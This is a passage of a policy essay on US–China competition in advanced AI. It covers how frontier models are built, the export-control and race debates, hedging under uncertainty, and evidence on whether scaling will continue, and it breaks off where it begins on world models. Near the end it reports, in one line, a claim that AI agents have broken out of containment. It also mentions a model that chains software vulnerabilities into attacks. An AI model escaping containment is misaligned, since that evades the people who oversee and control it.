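# US–China competition in advanced AI: making policy when no one knows which technical path will succeed

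## What the two countries are competing over, and what nobody knows yet

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments regard it as a source of economic and military strength. They compete over AI models, the chips that run them, the factories that make the chips, the everyday use of AI in offices, hospitals and armies, and its use in other countries. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an action plan that framed this competition as a race for dominance. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* compares that approach to the Cold War space race and describes it as a contest with "a single finish line and a single victor".

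Such a line may not exist. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that a country with human-level AI would still have to turn it into wealth or power. To do so, it would need to find valuable tasks that the AI does more cheaply than the alternatives, and it might sometimes fail. US officials therefore have to set policy without knowing how large the prize is.

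### Making a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Today's are mostly large language models, which produce text, computer code and actions on a computer by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. To make one, a company fills data centers with many thousands of specialised chips and connects them so that they can work on a single calculation. *Compute* is the term for this computing power, whether the company uses it to train a model or to run it afterwards.

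The company then gathers web pages, books and code as training data and cuts the text into tokens, fragments about the length of a short word. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or *weights*. In the first stage of training, the model receives some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After trillions of tokens, the weights hold a great deal of grammar, fact and reasoning, because all of these help predict the next token.

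At that point the model is good at continuing text but unreliable at following instructions. Developers train it further on examples of good answers, and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a computer can check the result, which is probably one reason models have improved so fast in both.

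*Scaling* means improving AI by using more compute, more data and larger models of broadly the same kind. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, describes scaling laws as the idea that performance rises at predictable rates as those quantities grow. A common rule of thumb puts the compute for the first stage of training at

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of weights in use for each token, and D the number of tokens. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, lists a mid-2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba with 22 billion active weights and about 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which implies some 36 trillion tokens. For Grok 4, which the American company xAI released the same month, Epoch's much shakier estimate is about a hundred times as many operations.

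Compute alone does not determine how capable a model is, though. A month after Grok 4 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored higher on Epoch's capabilities index with perhaps an eighth of Grok 4's training compute (this estimate is also shaky). Better data, better algorithms and know-how presumably made up the difference. Still, companies keep buying chips. According to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, the world's stock of AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

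All this spending produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, and what the company does with them matters a good deal for the rivalry. Most American labs keep the weights secret and sell access to the model over the internet. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes them, so that anyone can download the model, adapt it and run it on their own machines. Secrecy gives only partial protection because of *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one so that it acquires some of the same abilities. Distillation can be done without the weights, by using many accounts to ask the stronger model a great many questions, and American labs have accused several Chinese labs of doing this. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a US House committee, Chan (2026) takes the accusations seriously but says that distillation improves a model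 only to a limited extent and that Chinese labs' published research contains real innovations.

The work might lead to *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Definitions vary, and the CNAS report uses a looser one, human-level performance "on a wide variety of tasks". The work might also lead to *superintelligence*, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field. Some writers include the ability to improve itself without human help in the definition. The most dramatic arguments for racing depend on that ability, because a rival might never catch up with AI that keeps improving itself.

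### Where things stand in December 2026

US companies have the strongest models. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and a December 3 comparison in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI and is about three months behind the American frontier on Raschka's measure, which leaves out models the labs haven't released. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, is about six months behind. The American lead in chips is far larger. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, and that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute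 as Nvidia in 2026. China does better on use. Chan testified that by April, Chinese models had passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a leading site for sharing models.

### Three unknowns

The United States has a seven-to-one advantage over China in compute, but its models are only months ahead. This could mean that the lead is fragile, or that it will widen as the chips come into use. Which is right depends on questions that nobody can yet answer. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026) groups these questions under three headings, and the possible answers combine into eight worlds. Jake Sullivan was US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman built AI systems for the US government.

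**How far the current technical path leads.** A technical path is a family of methods that might lead to much more capable AI, and the current one is the scaled language model with reinforcement learning on top. Many frontier lab leaders expect scaling to keep working, in which case, Segal writes, superintelligence could arrive within three to five years. Other researchers doubt it. Sullivan and Feldman call the alternative "bounded and jagged" intelligence, meaning that progress reaches limits, at least for a while, and stays uneven, with superb results in mathematics or coding and weaker ones in judgment or physical work. Even that would have large military and scientific uses. Their framework covers whether AI reaches superintelligence but not by which method, and the method matters for research policy. Progress on the current path could level off while another path leads further, which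 would give an advantage to the country that had continued research on that other path.

If the current technical path leads to superintelligence, even a short lead could be decisive, and very heavy spending at the frontier makes sense. If progress levels off, the same money would do more good spreading existing AI or looking for the next path.

**How easily rivals can copy an advance.** *Fast following* means reproducing a rival's advance soon after it appears, without trying to get there first. A follower can distil the rival's model, steal its weights, or find better ways to train on older hardware. But the frontier may depend on things that are hard to copy, such as huge clusters of chips, unusual data and teams with years of practice. The evidence so far is mixed. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the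 Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Chinese labs have nevertheless stayed close. Chan attributes this to some combination of efficient engineering, smuggled chips, computing rented abroad and distillation, but doesn't say how much each contributes. The proportions matter because a lab that relies on distillation needs a stronger model to copy from and will tend to stay behind it, whereas a lab with better algorithms of its own might one day overtake its rivals.

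If advances are hard to copy, the first country to make them keeps a lasting gain in power (a *first-mover advantage*), so there is good reason to guard chips, weights and expertise closely. If copying is easy, everyone soon has even an expensive breakthrough, and it is better to invest in winning users abroad and defending against capabilities that rivals will shortly have. Sullivan and Feldman add that if progress compounds quickly, arriving first could matter even when copying is easy, because the leader starts on the next advance sooner.

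**Whether China is racing to the frontier or focusing on applications.** Chan thinks Chinese policymakers are not pursuing AGI and want AI as a general-purpose technology for manufacturing, health care, research and government services. The CNAS report, more tentatively, finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but is not the "North Star" it is in Silicon Valley, "at least not yet". Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do talk about reaching AGI. China's aims are hard to judge partly because outsiders can't easily tell what labs choose to do from what they are forced to do. A lab that cannot buy enough chips for a giant training run will work on efficiency and cheap deployment whatever its government would prefer, so smaller training runs are weak evidence that China is not aiming for the frontier.

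If Beijing is racing to build the most advanced AI, an American pause could let China take the lead, and an agreement on restraint becomes more urgent but harder to reach. If Beijing is focused on putting AI to use, the United States has more time to make its frontier systems safe, and the competition it risks losing is over factories, robots and foreign customers.

These unknowns affect one another, and US policy affects all of them. Tighter *export controls*, US restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, make it harder for China to catch up. Whether Beijing races or holds back will depend partly on how fast it thinks AI is advancing and how easy it thinks copying will be. Sullivan and Feldman suspect that if the United States reached superintelligence, China would start racing overnight. So even an accurate reading of Chinese intentions in 2026 could be out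 of date by the time a policy based on it takes effect.

### Hedges, and three ways to concentrate too much

A *hedge* is a measure that gives up some gain in the future one expects in order to limit the loss in others. For example, someone with a job interview at ten might take the seven o'clock train, although the eight o'clock would normally get them there in time. On most days, they lose an hour's sleep and gain nothing. But if the later train fails one day in twenty, the early start is worthwhile when missing the interview would be more than twenty times as bad as losing the hour. In general, a hedge is worthwhile when the loss it prevents, multiplied by the probability of the bad outcome, is greater than what it gives up. Railway records can supply that probability for trains. Nobody has such records for the arrival of superintelligence, and this causes most of the difficulty in hedging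 AI policy.

A hedge also has to match the risk. When critics say the United States has bet too heavily on one thing, they can mean any of three quite different bets.

The broadest complaint is about favouring AI over other technologies. Sullivan (2026), in *The Tech High Ground*, describes a rivalry that also includes semiconductors and biotechnology, and a country could lead in AI but fall behind in other technologies. Another complaint is about favouring frontier models over *diffusion*, the spread and everyday use of AI across an economy, a government or other countries. By Chan's figures, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, much of it on the data centers that frontier models need. China has made robots and other physical uses of AI a key target of a new $138 billion state venture fund.

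The narrowest complaint is about favouring one technical path over others. Rival paths include world models, which learn to predict how an environment will change when something acts on it, and systems modelled more directly on the brain. Chan says private firms lean toward improvements that will pay soon, while university researchers lack the compute for longer-term work. Segal puts federal spending on nondefense AI research at roughly $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, against more than $109 billion of private investment in 2024. So companies account for most of the concentration on one path, and the government can shift the balance only slightly.

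A remedy for one kind of concentration can make another worse. Subsidies for putting language models into hospitals would help diffusion but also make the country more dependent on those models. More money for biotechnology would reduce the harm if AI as a whole disappointed, but would help little if a Chinese laboratory got another kind of AI to work first. Concentration is also not always a mistake. If the current path does lead to superintelligence and the lead lasts, any money or chips diverted to something else will have made the most important outcome a little less likely. Anyone who recommends a hedge should be able to say roughly how large this risk is.

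An official who has to decide under these conditions needs to start by writing down the assumptions behind the present strategy, since nobody can check a belief that hasn't been stated. The next step is to gather evidence on each assumption, which will usually support only rough odds. The official can then use those odds to test each proposed policy in several futures, including ones where a favourite assumption fails, and see where the policy does real damage. Hedges should be chosen after this test, because before it the official can only guess which ones are needed. The last step is to settle in advance which observations would justify a change of course, and to revise the policy when they appear.

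## Listing the assumptions in current US strategy

Governments seldom publish the assumptions behind their policies, so an official who wants to list them has to infer them from what each administration did and the reasons it gave. In AI, the reason has very often been China. The *race framing* describes AI development as a contest that one country will win. Presidents who agreed on little else have used it to justify research money, lighter regulation, secrecy and military contracts.

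### How the race became policy

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and American technology companies soon used the news to their advantage. In 2018 the Senate held a hearing after a scandal over Facebook users' personal data. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Mark Zuckerberg told the senators that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

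In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, called for more federal research money, a five-fold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and commercial AI companies, and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. It cited China's progress as a reason for alarm. The US government acted on much of this. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir and Scale AI, which had both pressed for more military AI to counter China, won contracts worth up to $10 billion and $249 million respectively.

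In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment that makes them. ChatGPT came out a month later, and the belief then spread among officials that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got there first would dominate for good, which strategists call a *decisive strategic advantage*. The controls were in place before this argument became common in Washington, though concern about AGI had already played some part in them. Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* includes a passage in which Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher who interviewed people involved, calls the policy a high-stakes bet that American leverage could hold China back. The risks included lost exports to China.

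The Trump administration still treated AI as a race but changed what counted as winning. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for fewer regulatory barriers, faster approval of data centers, pressure against state AI laws, and quicker government purchases of AI, above all by the military. In AGORA's unofficial copy, *2025 AI Action Plan*, the first pillar begins with the demand that America have the most powerful AI systems and also lead in applying them. But several of the president's advisers didn't believe AGI was near. Sriram Krishnan called the idea a distraction. For David Sacks, then the White House "AI czar", winning meant the world running on American technology.

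This is a bigger change than the shared vocabulary suggests, because selling China a good chip helps the other side in a race to AGI but can count as a victory in a race for customers. Sacks, for example, argued that Chinese AI on American chips was better than Chinese AI on Chinese ones. Dean Ball, who helped draft the plan, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *The Bitter Lessons* that the word "race" also wrongly implies that the two countries agree on what they are racing toward.

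By May 2026 the White House science office had issued a memo against distillation, and a House committee had unanimously passed a bill on it, both aimed at Chinese labs. In September Trump unveiled a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement with six companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump combined the accord with support for more data centers (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026). That month the White House also took steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The administration still treats the race as a reason to build quickly, but no longer as a reason to rule out safety commitments or talks with Beijing.

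### The case for getting there first

The strongest case for staying ahead comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It appears in the company's May policy paper, *2028* (2026), and in a September essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

The argument is that a lab with more compute tends to discover more, because it finds better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need chips. Those discoveries then let the lab get more out of every chip. Once AI models can do some of the research, more compute also means more researchers, which strengthens this feedback loop. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, reports that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build its own successors.

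If research compounds like this, an early lead could grow. Anthropic expects the gap in chips to widen too, with Huawei's output falling to 2% of Nvidia's in 2027. It estimates that the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it also cut Chinese labs off from smuggled chips, foreign data centers and distillation. With that lead, a capability that an American lab released in 2028 would reach China in 2029 or 2030.

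The last part of the argument is about why it matters who leads. Governments have always needed many people to watch and punish a whole population, which has limited their ability to do so. AI could remove that limit. Anthropic also points to its Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them into attacks. If a Chinese lab had built it first, the Chinese state could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone had fixed the vulnerabilities. Amodei goes further and warns that China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

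Anthropic also argues that when two rivals are close, each has a reason to skip safety tests, and governments hesitate to make rules. A comfortable lead gives the leader time to be careful. Amodei can therefore want the United States to stay ahead of China and also want American companies to slow down, since they can use some of that time for safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that the United States should keep its export controls.

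None of this depends on the competition having a finish line. Anthropic warns that the word "race" falsely implies one, and describes a continuing contest for advantage. Critics who argue that there is no finish line have a good reply to the Action Plan's title, "Winning the AI Race", but so far not to Anthropic's position.

### Whether a lead would last

The claim that AI speeds up AI research has more support than it did a year ago. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* relies partly on the view that even optimistic researchers increasingly doubt a runaway takeoff, and Amodei's account of the summer makes that view harder to rely on. Faster research is still some way short of a runaway takeoff, and it helps both countries. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of using American models to speed up their own research, so the leader gains an advantage only if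 it has better models for AI research or many more chips to run them on.

The United States has many more chips than China, but that may not make its lead permanent. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) reports on simulations of an AGI leader and a follower under a wide range of assumptions. The results fall into two groups. In one, the lead erodes because of imitation and the difficulty of spending money quickly. In the other, feedback passes a threshold and even a modest lead compounds into extreme economic dominance.

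A simplified version (not RAND's own equation) shows why the threshold matters so much:

gap next year = gap this year × (1 + f − d),

where f is the rate at which feedback widens the gap and d is the rate at which imitation closes it. Suppose the lead is three months, feedback adds 50% a year and imitation removes 30%. After five years the lead is about seven and a half months. With the two rates swapped, it is about one month. Nobody has good measurements of either rate, and a fairly small error in one of them can turn a growing lead into a shrinking one.

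The RAND study also shows that a lead can compound even if AI doesn't improve itself. Using a product generates data that improves it, and profits pay for infrastructure that a follower can't afford. These two loops may favour different countries. American labs have far more revenue to reinvest, but China is a serious rival in usage. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has passed 100 million daily users, according to Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, a critique for the Asia Society. RAND found that the best remedy depends on which loop is operating, and that a follower gains much more by acting while the gap is small. If Chinese planners agree, they have good reason to act now.

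Graylin doubts that a lasting lead is possible. America's nuclear monopoly lasted four years. The gap between American and Chinese models, once estimated at 12 to 14 months, had shrunk to two or three by spring 2026, even as Washington tightened chip controls. Chinese models performed within a few percent of the best American models at about a tenth of the price, a pattern typical of commodities. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, similarly argues in Foreign Affairs that neither country can achieve true dominance in AI.

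The nuclear comparison is weaker than it looks, because atomic bombs didn't help anyone design better bombs. The shrinking gap is better evidence, but Anthropic replies that the gap is small because the controls leak and that it would widen if the government fixed the leaks. Graylin answers that distillation is common among all labs and that researchers in China now publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers, so copying can't explain most of their success. Neither side has shown what the gap would be without smuggling and distillation. The breakaway that Anthropic thought possible in 2026 hadn't appeared by December, at least among released models.

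Graylin also argues that Mythos's advantage in cybersecurity was brief, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched it on new benchmarks and was publicly available. The episode is evidence that one company can't keep a capability to itself for long, but because OpenAI is American, it doesn't show how soon a Chinese lab could have matched Mythos unaided.

### Whether a lead would give power

A lead in models gives a country power over others only if someone puts the models to use. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but criticises Amodei for skipping this step. A country might lead in solving mathematics problems and trail in factories, cyber defence or drones. Drones need minerals, components, production lines and trained units, which a higher benchmark score doesn't provide.

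Bauschard also finds it contradictory for Amodei to hold that AI might escape human control, yet would stay an obedient weapon in Chinese hands. This seems a little unfair. In the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says Chinese projects would risk losing control of AI and would be dangerous even if they kept it. The question of how a better model leads to military dominance is harder to answer, and Amodei's mention of drones does little to answer it.

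Militaries can be slow to adopt AI developed by their own countries' companies. Graylin writes that the US military may take more than 12 months to certify a model for sensitive work, and cites reports that planners of recent operations against Iran used a model that was 20 months old. Anthropic, by contrast, expects new capabilities to reach the field in weeks, though its example is an authoritarian regime. Graylin agrees that Chinese agencies face fewer delays. Together, these claims suggest that certification delays could erase a one-year lead in models, and that faster testing might be worth more to the Pentagon than a slightly better model.

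The argument about repression has a different weakness, which is that China doesn't need the best AI in the world to watch its own citizens. Anthropic describes the Chinese state as already doing this with facial recognition and data collection in Xinjiang, and models a year or two old would make it much cheaper. An American lead would do little to prevent such surveillance. It could do more to limit Chinese cyberattacks and the spread of Chinese systems to other governments, so these are better reasons to want a lead.

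People who agree about the American advantage still draw opposite conclusions from it. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with Trump's insistence on winning. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the country has room to slow down, because its real advantage is having about nine times China's compute, which matters much more than a few months of research. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, compares today's alarm to the late 1950s, when many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than the United States.

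### Who promotes the race, and how much that proves

Many of the people who talk most about the race have something to gain from it. The day after Trump's 2025 inauguration, Scale AI's chief executive ran a full-page ad in the *Washington Post* telling the president that America must win the AI war. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Action Plan and used it to argue for every proposal, including looser copyright rules on training data. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models, would let China take the lead.

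Some of this was salesmanship. According to a *New Yorker* account repeated by Transformer, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch.

The framing has also had effects abroad. The Action Plan came out during an AI conference in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant said its opening line, about a race for global dominance, had made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. Transformer argues more broadly that the race framing misreads Beijing, whose main AI programme doesn't mention AGI. Such beliefs can become true if each government responds to the other's speeches.

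But motive is weak evidence about whether the argument is right, and the interested parties want different things. Nvidia, which would like to sell more chips, calls export controls misguided and argues that America wins by sharing its technology. Anthropic, which buys chips and competes with Chinese labs, wants the controls tightened. Tarun Chhabra, who helped create the original controls as a technology adviser in the Biden White House, testified to the Senate for Anthropic that chips and the tools to make them are the most significant controllable factor in China's ability to catch up (Chhabra, 2025). His career might reflect conviction or a convenient match between the company's interests and the policy, and an outsider can't easily tell which.

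Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, isn't persuaded that Amodei's call to slow down is more credible for seeming to go against his own interest. Karpf notes that when Amodei made the proposal, Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and a company in the lead can benefit from a rule that slows everyone.

The critics have ties as well. Transformer discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded two of the think tanks that shaped Biden's policy and has close links with Anthropic. Graylin spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses Anthropic of treating its beliefs as religious doctrine. That charge would be more useful if it came with a test both sides accepted. An official would do better to ask what each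 speaker expects to happen to the gap over the next year than to rely on their speeches.

### What rides on the assumptions

In an August 2026 article in *Foreign Policy*, Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist and former Pentagon adviser, tried to estimate how much the United States would lose if the optimists were wrong. The figures here come from Huxiu's Chinese translation, *哈佛大学教授：美国正在豪赌AI，但要是赌输了怎么办？* ("Harvard professor: America is betting big on AI, but what if it loses?", 2026).

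AI companies made up over 40% of the value of the US stock market before SpaceX sold shares in June, and they accounted for 85% of the S&P 500's rise in 2026. AI start-ups took more than 80% of the world's venture capital in the first half of the year. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon had announced plans to spend over $1 trillion across 2025 and 2026, some of it borrowed. The consultancy Bain found that the industry would need $2 trillion in new revenue for the spending to be profitable. Meanwhile, DeepSeek was charging about 28 cents for the amount of output that cost $25 from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and it roughly matched that model on complex programming.

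Allison thinks a crash could be worse than those of 2000 and 2008 and could affect national security through the federal budget. The annual deficit is close to 6% of national income, and the government already spends more on interest than on defence. Treasury officials hope that AI will produce enough growth to ease the problem. If it doesn't, military plans will have to compete for less money while other countries are losing confidence in American power.

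These figures measure how exposed the country is to a crash but not how likely one is. They also combine a bet that AI will keep improving with a bet that the companies paying for it will profit, and the two could turn out differently. Investors lost fortunes on internet companies in 2000, but the internet went on to do most of what its promoters had promised. AI could likewise keep improving while many of the firms that paid for it go bankrupt, particularly if cheap copies hold down prices. Officials should therefore plan separately for a financial crash and for a halt in technical progress.

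In an essay for the Council for International Relations–Greece (CFIR), Ariel Levite and Athanasios Platias call the American strategy a concentrated wager or, in Allison's phrase, a "cosmic bet". They contrast it with China's portfolio, which includes AI, batteries, robotics, shipbuilding, energy, biotechnology and critical minerals. If one of these disappoints, the others still have value. Levite and Platias admit that China's approach brings waste, overcapacity and political rigidity, and they don't claim to know which strategy will win.

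The obvious objection is that AI may strengthen the other assets in the portfolio. Anthropic expects it to speed up research in semiconductors, biotechnology and materials, in which case a lead in AI would bring gains in those fields too. Levite and Platias reply that digital and physical power develop at different speeds. AI might help design a better submarine in months, but a country without shipyards would still need years to build them. This seems right for the next decade or so, unless AI and robots become able to build factories much faster than people do. But their argument mainly supports keeping shipyards, and only indirectly supports spending less on AI.

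Several of the assumptions behind current policy also conflict. The United States protects frontier AI as though breakthroughs were hard to copy, but promotes exports as though they were easy to copy. Sullivan and Feldman treat these as opposing positions. Doing both could work as a hedge, although it has resulted from changes of administration and competing lobbies more than from a plan.

| Policy | Assumption it needs | What happens if the assumption is false |
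|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment | Compute limits what Chinese labs can build, and China can't soon make enough of its own | US firms lose sales, China builds its own chip industry sooner, and the gap in models stays small |
| Faster approval of data centers | Larger clusters of chips will keep producing better AI that customers pay for | Companies and lenders hold idle buildings and bad debt, and a crash squeezes public budgets |
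| Light regulation | A short delay could cost the country a lasting lead | The country accepts more accidents to protect an advantage that would have faded anyway |
| Secrecy and action against distillation | Chinese labs can't work out the same methods for themselves | Rivals lose little time, while American researchers and customers put up with the restrictions |
| Exports of American AI | Foreign users who start with American technology will stay with it | Customers switch to cheaper Chinese models, and some exported chips train those models |
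| Military contracts with AI companies | The newest models give an advantage, and the armed forces can adopt them quickly | The forces pay for the frontier and fight with models that are a year or two old |
| Voluntary safety accord | Companies will restrain themselves while competing | Safety work gives way as soon as a rival gets close |

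## Judging whether today's technical path will go on working

Most of these policies are worthwhile only if language models keep improving through scaling and reinforcement learning, but some require more improvement than others. To justify new data centers, models only have to be good enough that customers will pay for them, whereas a lead of a few months is probably decisive only if it ends in superintelligence. If an official asks experts whether scaling will work without saying what it has to achieve, the experts will answer different questions, and the official may not notice.

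### The doubts of 2025

*Charting Multiple Courses to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by RAND in April 2025, argues against relying on "hyperscaling", the belief that AGI will emerge from language models if companies keep adding parameters, data and compute. *A World with Smart AI but Not Human-Level AI*, a 2025 article from the American Enterprise Institute, summarises the RAND paper's objections. The first two are that language models are just as confident when they are wrong, and that they seem to memorise more than they reason, because they have trouble with simple problems that have been reworded. The others are that high-quality training text is finite and that energy costs are becoming prohibitive. The RAND paper therefore recommends that the United States hold a portfolio of approaches in its competition with China, from neural networks with physical laws built into them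 to computing modelled on the brain.

Many specialists agreed. In a survey of 475 AI researchers from the same period, 76% thought that scaling up language models was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, according to Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*. RAND's *Research and Commentary* page lists a follow-up, *Hedging Our Bets, Revisited*, about how well the United States would cope if the next breakthroughs came from something other than larger language models.

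Even the doubters of 2025 thought AI was useful. AEI quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, who thought that even if development stopped with that spring's models, they would still bring a decade of major changes to medicine, law, education and coding. Models have improved enormously since then. It is therefore safe enough to plan on AI being useful, and the argument is now about stronger claims.

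### How the objections have fared

Of the criticisms of today's technical path, the claim that models merely memorise has held up worst. FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of the tier and solved the last problem in it that no earlier AI had solved.

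Solving an open problem is harder to dismiss than solving a benchmark problem, which has a known answer and may have resembled something in the training data. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart (The Decoder, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*). Later that year an OpenAI system solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) contrasts this with the models of 2023, which couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers.

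Patel quotes a more careful objection from the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without that ability, which is true but leaves open how far AI can get without it. *The End of Mathematics*, by the mathematician Litt (2026), sketches a future in which AI is robustly superhuman at mathematics and mathematical progress stalls anyway. Litt doesn't predict this, but the scenario shows that mathematics could produce many proofs without being a healthy science.

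RAND's worry about confident errors has held up better. A wrong answer does little harm in mathematics or programming, where a computer can catch it, but much other work has no such check. Negele, Juijn and colleagues call the result a "jagged frontier" in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (2025). At the end of 2025, a model that could automate hours of a junior programmer's work could not reliably run a small vending-machine business.

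The unevenness is still there in 2026, even within AI research. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), from November, covers the work that its researchers hand to AI agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures. In October, agents completed without human help 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

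These figures allow a rough test of the common idea that small errors must ruin any long task. If an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every hour, a six-hour task is like two three-hour tasks in a row, and the success rate should be 0.46 × 0.46, or about 21%. The actual rate for the longer band was 35%. For March, the same calculation gives 5%, and the actual rate was 13%. So errors accumulate more slowly than the simple model predicts, perhaps because agents find and fix some of them. Researchers may also give agents only those long tasks that look suitable, which would have the same effect on the figures. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) reports that on a separate test from Epoch AI and the evaluation group METR, AI systems completed programming tasks that would take a person a week, although they still could not complete the hardest tasks in July.

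The shortage of data has turned out to be less of a barrier than it looked. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes a study Patel did with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, comparing training text and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did. But the data improved mainly because researchers learned to filter it and to generate synthetic text, which they can keep doing after they have used up the internet. Reinforcement learning also helps, because each attempt at a problem with a checkable answer produces new training material.

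The remaining part of the objection is that current AI learns inefficiently. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* contrasts a Florida teenager, who must log 50 supervised hours to qualify for a driving licence, with the AI in Waymo's self-driving cars, which has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. Language models improve fast on tasks they can practise easily and a program can mark. Nobody has shown that they can learn an unfamiliar job from a few weeks of experience, as a new employee does.

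Energy and cost haven't stopped scaling so far. In the interview *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* (2026), the interviewer, Patel, and Dylan Patel, a chip industry analyst, expect total investment in AI to pass $10 trillion by the end of the decade and discuss whether borrowing on that scale could set off a debt crisis. Lenders may therefore stop funding scaling before it reaches physical limits, and progress could then stop abruptly even though the methods still worked.

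### What counts as the current path

The results of 2026 don't clearly refute RAND's paper or the 2025 survey, because both concerned scaling, and scaling alone didn't produce those results. Much of the recent progress in reasoning and coding came from reinforcement learning. A respondent who thought in 2025 that bigger language models would need another ingredient can claim to have been right, since the labs then scaled up reinforcement learning too.

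Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, has no patience with this sort of defence. The computer scientist recalls that twenty years ago even conservative colleagues would have said the time to panic was when AI agents broke out of containment and solved Millennium problems. Both have now happened, and Aaronson complains that sceptics keep naming some new feat as the real test. The complaint is fair, but believers can change the test too. If a company can add any new method and still call the result scaling, nothing could ever show that scaling had failed.

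It probably makes sense for policymakers to classify new ingredients by what a rival would need to use them. If a new ingredient runs on the same data centers and fits into the same models, the companies that lead today will probably adopt it, and the strategy will still work. If it needs different hardware, or years of data that the leaders don't have, another company or country could get ahead with it.

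### What the alternatives would add

A *world model* learns to predict states of an environment instead of tokens, using a function f such that

next state ≈ f(current state, action).

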